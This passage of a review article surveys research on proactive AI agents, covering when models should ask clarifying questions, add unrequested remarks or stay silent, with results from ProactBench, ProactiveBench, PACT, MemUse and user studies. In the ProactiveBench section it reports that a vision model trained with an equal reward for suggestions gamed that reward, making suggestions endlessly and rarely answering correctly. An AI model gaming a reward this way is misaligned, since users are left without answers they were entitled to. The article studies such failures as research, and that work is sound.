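| GPT-5.5 | 68.7% | 75.4% | 37.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.1% | 58.6% | 22.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 61.7% | 50.6% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 72.9% | 63.0% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 72.8% | 51.4% | 15.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.2% | 65.5% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4o | 33.8% | 18.5% | 8.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 67.4% | 64.4% | 7.4% |

The researchers correlated these rates with the models' scores on six standard benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, coding and instruction following. The average correlation was 0.80 for emergent triggers and 0.86 for critical ones, about as high as the benchmarks' correlations with one another. For these two types, skill at answering questions predicts proactive behaviour, at least in the sense that strong models do better than weak ones.

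For recovery triggers, the average correlation was only 0.51, with a 95% interval from 0.29 to 0.71. For example, Kimi K2.6 beats GPT-5.5 on one coding benchmark (89.6% to 85.0%) and comes within two points of it on another, but passes a fifth as many recovery triggers.

The paper may overstate how separate recovery is from other abilities. GPT-5.5 scores so far above the other models that it accounts for over half of the variance in recovery scores, and a single outlier can lower an ordinary correlation. Ranking the 16 models by their published pass rates gives a correlation of 0.71 between emergent and recovery triggers. Models that do well on emergent triggers, where scores closely track the standard benchmarks, also tend to do better on recovery triggers.

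Forgetting doesn't seem to explain the low recovery scores, because for 15 of the 16 models the pass rate did not clearly fall when the relevant detail was further back in the conversation. Of 1,079 failures by eight models, 44% were pleasant goodbyes with no content and 45% were repeats of the finished work. GPT-5.5's failures were mostly repeats, while GPT-4o's were mostly goodbyes.

GPT-5.4 was both planner and judge, so it might have favoured GPT-5.5, a closely related model. To test for this, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6 score seven models' replies in 50 of the conversations.

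| Judge | Best model overall | GPT-5.5's lead on recovery |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | 25.5 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Qwen3.5-397B | 8.2 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | Qwen3.5-397B | 5.0 points |

GPT-5.5 kept first place on recovery under every judge, but with a much smaller lead, and it lost first place overall. This check is incomplete because the new judges used rubrics that GPT-5.4 wrote. If those rubrics describe the kind of remark that OpenAI's models tend to make, changing the judge would not remove the advantage. Human raters agreed exactly with GPT-5.4 on 29 of 45 replies and differed by more than one step on only three.

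A blind comparison tested whether people want this kind of help. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote recovery replies normally, then wrote new ones with the rubric in its instructions. Eight people compared the two versions and preferred the rubric version in 80% of 144 comparisons, excluding ties. They preferred it 70% of the time even where the original had already passed.

This is decent evidence that people like a well-chosen extra remark when they read one. But the raters were reading somebody else's conversation, and their options were worded as "more helpful and proactive", which could lead them to reward proactivity whether or not they would have wanted it. The paper concludes that models fail at recovery by default, not because they lack the ability. The experiment doesn't quite establish this, because a rubric that describes a passing reply also reveals what to look for, and noticing it is much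 of the difficulty.

Every trigger in ProactBench is an opportunity, so the benchmark measures the share of opportunities that the agent takes ($h$ in the earlier notation) but not the share of other moments at which it speaks up anyway ($f$). An assistant that added a specific tip to every message, even when users had said goodbye and wanted to end the conversation, would score very well.

### Why models answer by default

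Common ground is linguists' term for the knowledge that two speakers know they share, and grounding acts are the things they say to build and check it. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) counts three kinds of grounding act: clarification questions, follow-up questions seeking more information, and messages that only acknowledge what the other person said. To compare people with models in the same position, the researchers used 100 conversations from each of three collections. At every turn by the expert (a supporter, a teacher or someone asking for donations), they gave GPT-3.5 the conversation so far and had it write its own version of the expert's next message. GPT-4 then labelled both versions.

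| Share of the expert's messages | Person | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional support: follow-up questions | 27.9% | 10.8% |
| Emotional support: clarification | 3.1% | 0% |
| Teaching: follow-up questions | 12.0% | 11.6% |
| Teaching: clarification | 3.8% | 0.6% |
| Persuasion: follow-up questions | 8.2% | 1.7% |
| Persuasion: clarification | 0.3% | 0% |

The paper's main finding is that the model's messages were, on average, 77.5% less likely than people's to contain a grounding act. GPT-3.5 did ask follow-up questions about as often as the teachers, but at different points in the conversation. Cohen's kappa between the teacher's follow-up questions and the model's was only 0.17, and for clarification it was close to zero in all three collections. A model can therefore match a person's overall rate of asking without asking when a person would.

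Real chat logs show a similar imbalance. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) reports that models were three times less likely than humans to seek clarification. This widely quoted comparison needs care because the humans were users, who have a different role from the models. In logs from ChatGPT and Bing Chat, users clarified in 6% of their turns and the models in 2%. In MultiWOZ, where a person plays the assistant, that person clarified in 2% of turns, the same rate as the models in the chat logs.

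MultiWOZ tasks are simple bookings, which may need less clarification, so this doesn't prove that models ask enough. The users' behaviour suggests they don't, since corrections and rephrased requests made up 23% of users' turns with the models but only 7% with the human assistants. One such turn raised the probability of another from 12% to 30% in the ChatGPT logs. The models also often wrote more where they might have asked a question. The researchers judged that 45% of the models' turns gave more than the user had reasonably requested, compared with 5% for the human assistants.

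Training probably explains much of this habit. Developers first train a model to imitate good replies to instructions. They then usually show labellers two replies to the same message and train the model to produce the kind they prefer. If the labeller sees only one turn, the calculation at the start of this section applies again. An answer about a hotel near King's College looks helpful at once, while the benefit of asking "Which Cambridge?" comes in a later message that the labeller never sees. A labeller who assumes the user means Cambridge, England, will find the question pointless.

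The direct evidence for this explanation is mixed. In the earlier study, Shaikh and colleagues compared a version of the open model Mistral before and after preference training, and concluded that such training erodes grounding. On the emotional-support conversations, follow-up questions fell from 20.0% of messages to 16.0%, but acknowledgements rose from 12.1% to 19.1% and clarification questions from 0.5% to 0.9%. The model agreed less with people about where to use each of the three acts, but these drops were within the margin of error.

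Two versions of GPT-3.5 differed much more. The one OpenAI built to follow single instructions included follow-up questions in 29.4% of its messages, slightly more than people did, while the chat version included them in 10.8%. GPT-4, a far more capable model, included them in only 12.3%. Since the two versions of GPT-3.5 are closely related, the frequency of follow-up questions seems to depend more on how a developer trains a model than on the model's knowledge.

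Retraining can shift the habit far in the other direction, as it did for Qwen3.5-27B on VagueBench. CollabLLM addresses the cause of the labelling problem by scoring a reply on the simulated conversation that follows, so a question gets credit for what the user's answer makes possible.

Prompting takes fewer resources but is less precise. When Shaikh and colleagues added instructions to encourage grounding, the chat version of GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions in 42.3% of its emotional-support messages, about one and a half times as often as people did. Its agreement with people about where to ask rose to a kappa of 0.26, which is still low.

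### Where passive answering does as well

On some tasks, an agent does no worse by answering straight away. Laban and colleagues also tested translation from German, with the user supplying two more sentences of a document on each turn. GPT-4o scored 35.9 on whole documents and 40.9 on split ones. The scale measures overlap with a reference translation, and the researchers don't treat the difference as an improvement. Each sentence can be translated more or less on its own, so an early answer involves no guess that a later message could contradict.

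Passive answering can also work well when users know exactly what they are missing. Chen, Batchelder and colleagues (2025) built LlamaPIE, an assistant that listens to its wearer's conversations and whispers one to three words through a headset when it predicts that the wearer needs help. In their test, each of 15 participants spent a few minutes memorising a page about a subject such as quantum mechanics or an invented person's life, then answered one easy and two difficult questions about it in conversation. Participants did this once without help, once with LlamaPIE, and once with GPT-4o in a browser, where they had to type their own queries.

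| Condition | Accuracy | Seconds before answering | Disruption, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 37.0% | 3.3 | – |
| GPT-4o, when asked | 88.9% | 13.4 | 4.7 |
| LlamaPIE, unprompted | 86.7% | 4.9 | 2.4 |

The passive assistant was about as accurate as the proactive one, LlamaPIE. With three questions for each of 15 people, they differed by one answer out of 45. Participants answered more than eight seconds sooner with LlamaPIE and found it much less disruptive, but a benchmark that scored only the answers would not measure either advantage.

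Part of that advantage comes from the headset, because typing a query mid-conversation is awkward however good the reply. But five participants tried a spoken version of GPT-4o that gave equally short answers through the same headset, and they still took 11.7 seconds on average. They also complained that the other person could hear them asking. Having to ask therefore seems to be a real disadvantage in live conversation, though five people are a small sample. The control condition also always came first, so practice may have contributed to both assistants' scores.

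The questions also made it unusually obvious when a participant needed help, because somebody had just asked for a fact that the participant either remembered or didn't. In the medical study, by contrast, participants didn't know which symptoms to mention, so an assistant that waits for the right query may never receive it.

LlamaPIE separates deciding when to speak from answering. A one-billion-parameter model follows the conversation and decides when the wearer might need help, and an eight-billion-parameter model then writes a reply or stays silent. On recordings of mock job interviews, with only a prompt to guide it, the larger model replied all 185 times the smaller one triggered it. It also replied every time after training on examples that always contained a reply. It learned to stay silent only when at least a quarter of the training examples contained no reply. In the version Chen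 and colleagues chose, it stayed silent 121 out of 222 times, and a model judge rated the replies it gave as more useful.

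## Does a higher proactive rate mean a better agent?

Taking the initiative more often makes an agent better only if the extra questions and remarks are worth more to the user than the trouble they cause. In the earlier comparison of guessing and asking, if the agent guesses the right Cambridge 70% of the time and a right answer is worth 1, asking is better than guessing only when the trouble caused by the question is less than 0.3 on the same scale.

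This limit depends on the situation. When a right answer is worth 10, any question that costs less than 3 is worth asking. When users pick the wrong option 10% of the time, an agent that follows their reply is right 90% of the time, and the limit falls to 0.2. When the reply would not change what the agent does, the limit is zero. For example, an agent has no reason to ask whether the user wants breakfast if the same hotel suits them best either way.

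Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turn this reasoning into a rule for language models. The value of a question $q$ is

$$\text{VoI}(q) = \sum_y P(y \mid q)\,V(b_y) - V(b)$$

where $V(b)$ is the expected value of the agent's best action under its current beliefs $b$, and $b_y$ stands for its beliefs after hearing the answer $y$. The agent asks the question whose value exceeds its cost by the most, and acts once no question is worth its cost.

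In their experiments, agents that asked a fixed number of questions did better with more questions up to a point, then worse. One test mixed guessing an animal (worth 1) with diagnosing a patient (worth 10). The best fixed number of questions was 15 with a penalty of 0.01 per question and five with a penalty of 0.05, while at 0.20 it was best to ask nothing. The researchers' rule beat every alternative at penalties up to 0.05, but at 0.20 it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked scored 0. The rule relies on the model's own probabilities, which were less accurate for diagnosis than for animals, so it may have overestimated how much its questions would help.

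Acting first can be better still if the user can easily correct a mistake. In the example, the agent guesses wrong 30% of the time. If each correction carries a penalty of 0.2, acting first has an average penalty of 0.06, which is less than the 0.1 penalty for asking a question every time. Asking is better only when the penalty for a correction is more than about three times the penalty for a question. A user can easily correct a bad suggestion in a list of hotels, but may lose money on a non-refundable booking in the wrong Cambridge.

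*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* describes an assistant that estimates the value of asking a question and of answering directly before each reply. When users could correct its answers, it often calculated that a question would add nothing. In a test of planning household tasks, where it couldn't rely on corrections, it satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences. A model the researchers trained to ask questions satisfied 44%, although it asked about five times as many questions.

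### Act, ask or wait

An agent that watches what the user is doing can also wait. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) sets out twelve principles for systems that share the initiative with their users. According to several of them, a system deciding whether to act should weigh the benefits and drawbacks of acting under uncertainty, consider the user's attention, and use dialogue to resolve important doubts without bothering the user needlessly.

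His example is LookOut, a program that reads the email a user has just opened and estimates the probability $p$ that they want to schedule something. It can open the calendar and fill in an appointment, ask whether the user would like that, or do nothing. The expected utility of acting is

$$p\,u(\text{act, wanted}) + (1-p)\,u(\text{act, unwanted})$$

and the formulas for asking and waiting have the same form. Suppose that acting is worth 1 if the user wants help and 0 if they don't, that waiting is worth 0 and 1 respectively, and that asking is worth 0.8 either way. Acting is then worth $p$, waiting $1-p$ and asking 0.8. LookOut should wait when $p$ is below 20%, ask between 20% and 80%, and act above 80%.

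Now suppose the user is concentrating on something else, and the interruption reduces the value of asking to 0.6. The program should then ask only when its estimate is between 40% and 60%. Its ask rate falls, although its decisions are as good as before. The rate will also fall if the program gets better at reading email, because more of its estimates will be close to 0% or 100%.

Other principles are meant to limit the harm from wrong guesses. If LookOut can't identify the day of a meeting, it shows the whole week. If the user ignores its question, it makes an apologetic gesture and disappears.

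Timing also matters, but a rate of proactive responses counts a well-timed offer and a badly timed one equally. Horvitz recorded how long people read a message before opening the calendar and found that they spent longer on longer messages, up to a limit. LookOut delays its offers accordingly. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* cites later research in which people's results on a task depended on when they were interrupted. Horvitz didn't test in that paper whether LookOut's thresholds left users better off, so the paper supports the reasoning more than any particular setting.

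### What the agent tries to find out

In *Asking for What Was Never Requested*, Levy, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) argue that research on proactive agents has mostly looked at whether and when an agent acts, and seldom at what it tries to find out. In their example, a customer wants to change the boots in an order to size 8 but cannot remember the order number or the account's email address. One agent asks for these details sixteen times and never changes the boots. Another uses the customer's name and ZIP code to find the account, then finds the order and the size-8 boots. The first agent would be rated far more proactive if proactivity were measured by the number of questions put to the customer.

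The study represents each task as a need graph, whose points are the pieces of evidence the task requires. An arrow leads from one piece to another if the agent can't name the second until it has found the first. In the boots example, the account leads to the order, which leads to the boots. Horizontal proactivity means pursuing something unstated that the agent can already name, such as the account. Vertical proactivity means pursuing something that only new evidence reveals, such as the order.

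The simplest score is coverage, the share of required evidence that the agent finds. Depth-weighted recall gives more credit for evidence further along a chain, with weights of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 for the first three levels. An agent that found the account and the order but not the boots would score 67% on coverage and $(0.5+1)/(0.5+1+1.5)$, or 50%, on depth-weighted recall. Breadth counts the lines of inquiry that the agent takes past their first step.

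Levy and colleagues got these graphs from three existing benchmarks, whose questions need several facts and come already broken down into steps. A step in one of them, MuSiQue, might read "What is the birthplace of #1?", where #1 is the answer to step 1. A program can then score an agent's transcript without a model judge. The agent's "questions" in these tests are searches of a small set of paragraphs, so they use computing time but don't bother anyone.

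The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to ask better questions. They stopped each recorded run partway, sampled eight possible next questions, and continued the run from each question. The model learned to prefer the questions whose continuations found the evidence sooner. A second model, which the training left unchanged, updated the draft answer, so any difference in the evidence came from the questions.

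The study compares two agents after equal numbers of questions on each task, so that neither can score well just by asking more. The table shows results for the original model with a prompt and for the trained model, on 200 tasks from each benchmark. The last two columns are for runs in which each model chose when to stop asking, up to a limit of eight questions.

| Benchmark | Coverage after equal numbers of questions | Questions asked | Answer score |
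|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 78.3% → 89.5% | 5.9 → 4.2 | 41.1 → 43.6 |
| StrategyQA | 78.4% → 85.5% | 6.0 → 3.0 | 43.5 → 43.1 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 88.2% → 93.1% | 3.0 → 2.3 | 61.4 → 64.5 |

The trained model asked fewer questions and got more from each. On MuSiQue, it found more evidence with a limit of four searches than a model 15 times its size did with a limit of 24. When the researchers replaced its questions with the same number drawn at random from other tasks, coverage fell by 35 points on MuSiQue and 63 on StrategyQA. The proactive rate would not show this drop, because the number of questions stayed the same.

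However, the better evidence hardly improved the answers. None of the changes in the last column was large enough to rule out chance. On MuSiQue, the researchers calculate that the extra evidence should raise the answer score by about 4.3 points, which is slightly too small for their sample to detect. On StrategyQA, the trained model often stopped before finding the evidence it needed.

The coverage scores also overstate how well every agent does. On MuSiQue, each search returns five of only 20 paragraphs, so even a poor question may find something useful. Levy and colleagues acknowledge that most of the arrows in their graphs don't prevent an agent from finding evidence early. The results are therefore weaker evidence of an agent's ability to follow a chain of clues than the term "vertical" suggests.

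The customer-service results are closer to what a user would care about. The researchers used the trained model, without further training, in an agent that served simulated customers. It completed 34% of 25 retail tasks with one prompt and 32% with another, while the original model completed 13% and 12%. It also asked about 1.3 fewer questions per conversation. The larger model completed 17% and 19%, and its customers had to send between one and two more follow-up messages. A one-third success rate is still poor, and 25 tasks is a small sample, but the trained model did better on ten tasks and worse on none.

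Two people also rated some of the questions. They agreed on whether a question reached a need the user hadn't stated in 88% of cases (kappa 0.76). They agreed on which of two questions was the better move in 68% of pairs, with a kappa of only 0.24. Labellers can therefore agree on whether a question is proactive but disagree on whether it is good. The training rule, which ranks questions by what they lead to, matched each rater about as often as the raters matched each other.

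### When to stop

An agent can choose good questions and still ask too many or too few. Levy and colleagues measure stopping with two rates, calculated over every point where the agent could ask or stop. The first is how often it asks while evidence is missing, and the second is how often it stops once it has all the evidence. These correspond to $h$ and $1-f$ in the earlier notation for opportunities.

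The table shows how different kinds of training affected these rates on 132 MuSiQue tasks set aside for development. The gain is each trained model's coverage minus the prompted model's after a similar number of questions.

| Training | Asks when evidence is missing | Stops when it has everything | Questions per task | Gain in coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, prompt only | 96.4% | 15.3% | 6.29 | – |
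| Imitating good decisions | 86.8% | 95.1% | 3.05 | +4.9 points |
| Preferring the better question | 86.0% | 98.7% | 2.47 | +16.7 points |
| Preferring to ask while evidence is missing | 99.6% | 10.1% | 6.95 | −0.5 points |
| Final version | 94.2% | 42.7% | 4.23 | +15.7 points |

The version that asked the most questions got the least information from them. The version that asked the fewest got the most, but it also stopped too early more often than any other. The final version is a compromise, and it still keeps asking in more than half of the cases where it already has everything it needs. In a search this wastes some computing, but in a conversation it would be over-asking, and the user would have to answer the extra questions.

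### When the rate rises and the results don't

ProactiveBench, the test of models that read images, shows how a reward for proactive behaviour can go wrong. De Min and colleagues trained two models with a reward of 1 for the right answer, 0 for a wrong one and $r$ for a valid suggestion, such as asking the user to move an object that blocks the view. Each training example was a single turn, so a model maximised its expected reward by answering when its chance of being right was above $r$, the same threshold as in the hotel example, and making a suggestion otherwise. If $r$ is 1, a valid suggestion always gets at least as much reward as an answer.

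Before training, Qwen2.5-VL-3B averaged 0.4 suggestions per sample and was right 11.0% of the time. With $r = 0.75$, it averaged 1.2 suggestions and its accuracy rose to 38.6%. With $r = 1$, it averaged 15.1 suggestions and rarely gave a correct answer. On one dataset of video frames, its accuracy was 55.6% with $r = 0.75$ and 5.4% with $r = 1$. Equal rewards ($r = 1$) did not have this effect on the other model, LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B, which reached 40.7% accuracy with 3.7 suggestions per sample.

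Simpler ways of raising the rate did little to improve accuracy. A hint in the prompt added 1.9 suggestions per sample on average but raised accuracy only to 25.8%, no better than random choice. In 16% of cases the models kept making suggestions until they ran out of steps. When the models could see their earlier turns, suggestions rose from 0.5 to 1.8 per sample and accuracy fell by seven points. Similarly, on VagueBench, the prompt that made Qwen ask about vague requests also made it ask about complete ones.

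De Min and colleagues also replaced the valid suggestions with absurd ones, such as rewinding the video when the image was a sketch. InternVL3-8B, which seldom made suggestions, then made 90% fewer. LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna-7B, which made many, chose the absurd suggestions 49% of the time, up from 37% for the valid ones. Its high rate seems to come from avoiding the option "I do not know" rather than from recognising what would help.

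For agents that listen to conversations, the main danger is false alarms. *From Reactive to Proactive* presents ProVoice-Bench, a benchmark of 1,182 recordings. The agent should speak up in some of them, such as when the user gives the wrong time for a meeting in their calendar, and stay silent in the rest. The published figures imply that about half the recordings are of each kind, so we can work out how often each model spoke. The last column estimates what share of each model's interruptions would be justified if only 5% of moments called for one and the model's recall and false positive rate stayed the same.

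| Model | Recall | False positive rate | Accuracy | Spoke | Justified at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-Audio-R1 | 94.1% | 86.6% | 53.8% | 90% | 5% |
| Step-Audio-R1, reasoning first | 87.6% | 29.1% | 79.3% | 58% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Omni, reasoning first | 74.2% | 16.9% | 78.7% | 46% | 19% |

The most proactive model is barely more accurate than random guessing. With reasoning, it misses a few more opportunities but interrupts needlessly a third as often. But when the cue is a sound such as an alarm, reasoning raises the same model's false positive rate from 36% to 68%.

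The two models that reason first are about equally accurate on the benchmark, but the choice between them depends on how often the user needs help. If only 5% of moments needed an interruption, Qwen3-Omni would be right 83% of the time and Step-Audio-R1 72%. Even so, four out of five interruptions from Qwen3-Omni would be unwanted, and most people would probably switch it off.

### Putting accuracy and asking into one score

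He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, try to capture the trade-off in a single number. They simulated a household robot that helps one person over several days and can ask a question before it acts. Their measure, Clarification Utility, is

$$U = \frac{\text{accuracy}}{1 + \text{questions per step}}$$

A robot that is right 80% of the time and asks one question every four steps scores $0.8/1.25$, or 0.64.

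Robots that could ask questions generally did better than those that had to guess, but the ones that asked most were not the most efficient. One version, prompted with worked examples, was highly accurate but asked more often than any other. Another, prompted without examples, also asked often but gained less. Two trained versions reached strong accuracy with fewer questions. He and colleagues describe two ways to fail, under-asking (acting while still unsure) and over-asking (gaining accuracy by asking too many questions).

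The formula penalizes questions heavily. An extra question raises $U$ only if it raises the expected number of correct steps by more than $U$ itself, so the required gain grows as the robot's score improves. A robot that scores 0.6 would lower its score by asking a question that lifts its chance of being right from 0.7 to 1, since the gain is only 0.3. A robot that never asks and is right 60% of the time scores 0.6, while one that is right 90% of the time but asks four questions every five steps scores 0.5. Many people would prefer the second robot, especially if mistakes had serious consequences.

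He and colleagues acknowledge that penalising every question equally is a simplification. It would be safer to report accuracy and the number of questions separately, as they also do, and let readers choose the penalty.

### Choosing which remarks to add

Agents can volunteer too much information as well as ask too many questions. The system in *PROPER Agents* (Kaur, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) limits how much unrequested information it gives. It starts with an ordinary reply, and a trained model then lists things that matter to the task but that the user hasn't mentioned. The system adds a limited number of these to the reply, with at most one clarifying question. For example, when a user with type 1 diabetes asked what would happen if they caught the coronavirus, the system added advice on vaccination and other conditions that raise the risk.

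GPT-5 compared the results with the ordinary replies on a scale from 0 to 5.

| Subject | Llama 8B alone | With PROPER | Share of comparisons PROPER won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 2.19 | 3.86 | 89% |
| Online shopping | 2.34 | 4.06 | 93% |
| Programming contests | 1.26 | 2.13 | 84% |

With PROPER, this small model also beat GPT-4 in 70% of medical comparisons and 76% of shopping ones, but in only 31% of programming ones. The same amount of initiative can help a lot in one subject and little in another, because a patient may not know what to mention, while a programming contest problem states everything that matters.

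The study gives less support to the idea that the benefit comes from restraint. The judge was instructed to reward appropriate proactive guidance, which favours a system built to supply it. Kaur and colleagues varied two weights that affect which considerations the system picks, but not how many it adds. They report that weaker weights lowered quality for medical and shopping questions. Their figures show this for medical questions, but with Llama the shopping score rose from 3.96 to 4.17 with weaker weights. A direct test would vary the number of considerations and look for the point at which people find the extra advice a nuisance.

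### Two agents with the same ask rate

Suppose 20 of 100 requests are ambiguous and the rest are clear. Two agents each ask a question on 20 requests. Agent A asks about 18 ambiguous requests and two clear ones, while agent B asks about two ambiguous requests and 18 clear ones. As before, an agent that guesses on an ambiguous request is right 70% of the time, an agent that asks is always right, and each question carries a penalty of 0.1. Both agents always answer clear requests correctly.

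| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Ask rate | 20% | 20% |
| Misses (ambiguous requests without a question) | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| False alarms (clear requests with a question) | 2 of 80 | 18 of 80 |
| Information gained per question | 0.79 bits | 0.09 bits |
| Expected right answers | 99.4 | 94.6 |
| Right answers minus the cost of questions | 97.4 | 92.6 |

An agent that never asked would score 94, so agent A is better than a passive agent and agent B is worse, even though A and B ask at the same rate. An agent that asked every time would get all 100 answers right but score 90, the lowest of the four.

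The information per question is easy to calculate here because the probabilities are known. For a real agent, researchers can estimate it from a model's own probabilities, as in the earlier measure of gain for clarification questions. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) applies the same idea to agents that use tools.

In longer conversations, misses and false alarms must also account for when the agent stops asking questions. If it asks one good question and then acts too soon, that is a miss, and if it keeps asking after it has enough information, that is a false alarm. Counting only whether it asked at all would hide both errors.

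User effort also needs its own measure, because choosing between two cities takes a second, while finding an old order number may take ten minutes or prove impossible. Researchers could record the time people spend answering, or at least the number of messages they send. The burden of a question also depends on what else needs the person's attention. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers agents whose separate tasks all depend on the same person. If an agent searches for the missing information itself, that person is free to help with another task. Asking can make sense if the agent has other work to do while it waits for the answer. None of these measures would capture a change in how carefully users check the agent's work.

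Researchers who don't want to set a penalty for each question can report the penalty at which asking stops being worthwhile. Agent A's 20 questions produce 5.4 more right answers than never asking, so they are worthwhile as long as the penalty for each is less than 0.27 right answers. Agent B's 20 questions produce only 0.6 more, so the penalty must be less than 0.03. To calculate this figure for a real agent, researchers need to run it on the same tasks with its questions switched off.

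## How do people respond when an agent takes the initiative?

People who answer an agent's clarification questions are more satisfied with its response, but they also check the response less and accept more of its mistakes. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found this in an online experiment with 180 people.

### Questions and checking

Participants each used an assistant for three everyday decisions, such as choosing earbuds or renting an apartment. Every decision had three parts, and each part combined a firm requirement with a preference that the brief left open. In one scenario, the user needs a smart lock in place within a week but may want to install it themselves or have somebody else do it. Each decision went like this:

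1. The participant sent a request that the researchers had written, with all the requirements in it.
2. For half of the participants, the assistant asked about their preferences on two of the three parts and offered two options for each. For the other half, it asked nothing.
3. The assistant gave a response of about 200 words, with one paragraph on each part.
4. The participant either accepted the response unchanged or marked paragraphs to change and wrote a follow-up request.

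The researchers had prepared all the responses in advance. Each participant received three: one met every requirement, and the other two each broke one requirement. If the assistant had asked about a preference, the responses always followed the participant's answer, even when they broke another requirement. For example, someone who wanted to install the lock themselves might be offered one they could install but that would take two weeks to arrive.

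| Measure | No questions | Two questions | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time reviewing the response | 80.7 s | 55.0 s | Yes |
| Time on the decision page | 81.0 s | 60.4 s | Yes |
| Opened a source | 46% | 37% | No |
| Accepted unchanged, all responses | 46% | 60% | Yes |
| Accepted unchanged, correct responses | 61% | 76% | Yes |
| Accepted unchanged, faulty responses | 39% | 52% | Yes |
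| Named the error in a follow-up request | 38% | 30% | No |
| Said afterwards that they had noticed the error | 50% | 40% | No |
| Felt that the assistant understood their needs (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.4 | Yes |
| Satisfaction (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.3 | Yes |
| Felt a need to double-check (1–7) | 5.7 | 5.1 | Yes |
| Usefulness of the response (1–7) | 5.4 | 5.6 | No |
| Mental demand (1–7) | 3.8 | 3.6 | No |

Ratings of trust in the assistant did not differ significantly either. Acceptance rose by 15 percentage points for correct responses and 13 for faulty ones, so the questions made people more willing to accept any response without making them better at telling correct responses from faulty ones.

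The extra mistakes that people accepted were almost all in the parts that the questions had touched.

| Faulty responses | No questions | Error in a part not asked about | Error in a part asked about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the whole response | 39% | 43% | 60% |
| Kept the faulty paragraph | 57% | 59% | 72% |
| Named the error | 38% | 37% | 23% |

All the differences between the last two columns are significant. The first two columns are nearly the same, although people who had answered questions spent less time on the whole response.

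Zheng and colleagues suggest two explanations. Answering a question and seeing the answer reflected in the response may make that part of the decision feel settled. Or people may like a paragraph that fits their preference and so read it less critically. The study can't separate the two, because in the prepared responses, paragraphs on the parts asked about followed the participant's choice, while the others followed an option picked at random. Some of the extra acceptance was justified, since requests for changes based on taste fell from 19% of responses to 11%. A study could separate the explanations by giving some participants a response that fits preferences the assistant already has on file, without asking them anything.

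The shorter times are ambiguous too. People who answered questions had already thought about some of the options, so they may have needed less time to read about them. They spent about 46 seconds less in total on each response, but this excludes the time they spent answering the questions, so the questions may not have saved any time.

The experiment also fixed the number of mistakes, whereas real clarification questions should prevent some. People accepted 39% of faulty responses when the agent asked no questions and 52% when it did, so asking would have to reduce the number of faulty responses by a quarter to keep accepted errors from increasing. Good questions might well do this when the request is ambiguous. But the errors here broke requirements that the user had already stated, and asking about something else would not obviously prevent those.

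The participants had nothing at stake, and two thirds of the responses were faulty, which is probably more than most people expect from an assistant. A careful reader could also find every error by comparing the response with the brief. In a pilot with 21 people, six identified a broken requirement but only one identified a factual error, so the researchers left factual errors out of the main study. We don't know whether questions also make people less careful about facts.

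### Bringing up earlier conversations

An agent can also take the initiative by mentioning something from an earlier conversation. *MemUse* (Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara, 2026) studied this with an AI diary companion called Luke, which 40 people used for four months. Users rated each of 1,872 sessions from 1 to 7, and the researchers compared each rating with that person's own average. They excluded 11 people from this analysis, mostly for giving nearly the same rating every time.

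In 66 confirmed cases, Luke raised an earlier topic unprompted, for instance by asking how a trip had gone. In another 73, the user asked whether Luke remembered something or referred back to it. A model judge scored the unprompted recalls for accuracy, by checking the details against summaries of earlier sessions, and for timing, by judging whether the user's last message invited the recall. The table includes four candidates that human annotators had rejected as recalls.

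| Score | Accuracy | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Fully supported: 46 | Clearly invited: 32 |
| 1 | Partly supported: 21 | Loosely related: 29 |
| 0 | Made up: 3 | Mistimed: 9 |

When Luke brought up the past unprompted, the accuracy of its recall was unrelated to satisfaction (a correlation of −0.05). When users brought it up, they rated sessions higher if Luke's reply showed that it remembered (0.29). This fits the idea that people notice forgetting most when they are relying on the agent to remember.

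However, the first correlation compares accurate recalls with inaccurate ones, so it can't show whether users would have been happier if Luke had never mentioned the past. Most recalls were also accurate, and this lack of variation makes a correlation harder to detect.

The samples are also small. The correlation of 0.29 comes from 48 sessions with 16 people, and its rough 95% interval runs from about 0 to 0.5. The correlation for unprompted recalls comes from the 64 recalls in sessions with usable ratings, and its interval runs from about −0.3 to 0.2. The intervals overlap, and the difference between the two correlations could be due to chance.

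The clearest sign of harm comes from mistimed recalls, such as one that interrupts a topic the user has just opened. Eight of these occurred in sessions with usable ratings, where satisfaction was about half a standard deviation below the user's average. But across all unprompted recalls, the timing score did not predict satisfaction. A bad day could also explain both the mistimed recall and the low rating, because someone who arrives upset may rate the session lower and be less interested in last week's news.

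When Luke raised a topic, users continued it in only 30% of cases. In one conversation, Luke asked about the day of the user's "little superhero", and the user replied that he had just had a serious fight with his wife.

Judges can disagree about whether the same remark is good. ProactBench rewards useful remarks made after the user has finished, but MemUse treats a recall as mistimed if it draws the user back into the conversation as they are saying goodbye.

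### How often an agent should speak

*Proactive Conversational Agents with Inner Thoughts* directly varied how much initiative its agent took. The agent writes possible remarks as it follows a group chat and scores each one on criteria such as relevance. The researchers drew these criteria from interviews with 24 people about why they had spoken up or held back in online chats. If nobody in particular has been invited to speak, the agent posts its best remark when the score passes a threshold, so a lower threshold makes it more talkative.

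Twelve people, in six pairs, chatted for ten minutes with each of three versions on the messaging service Slack:

- The "non-stop chatter" usually spoke even when it had little to add. If no remark passed its threshold, it still posted a quick one 70% of the time.
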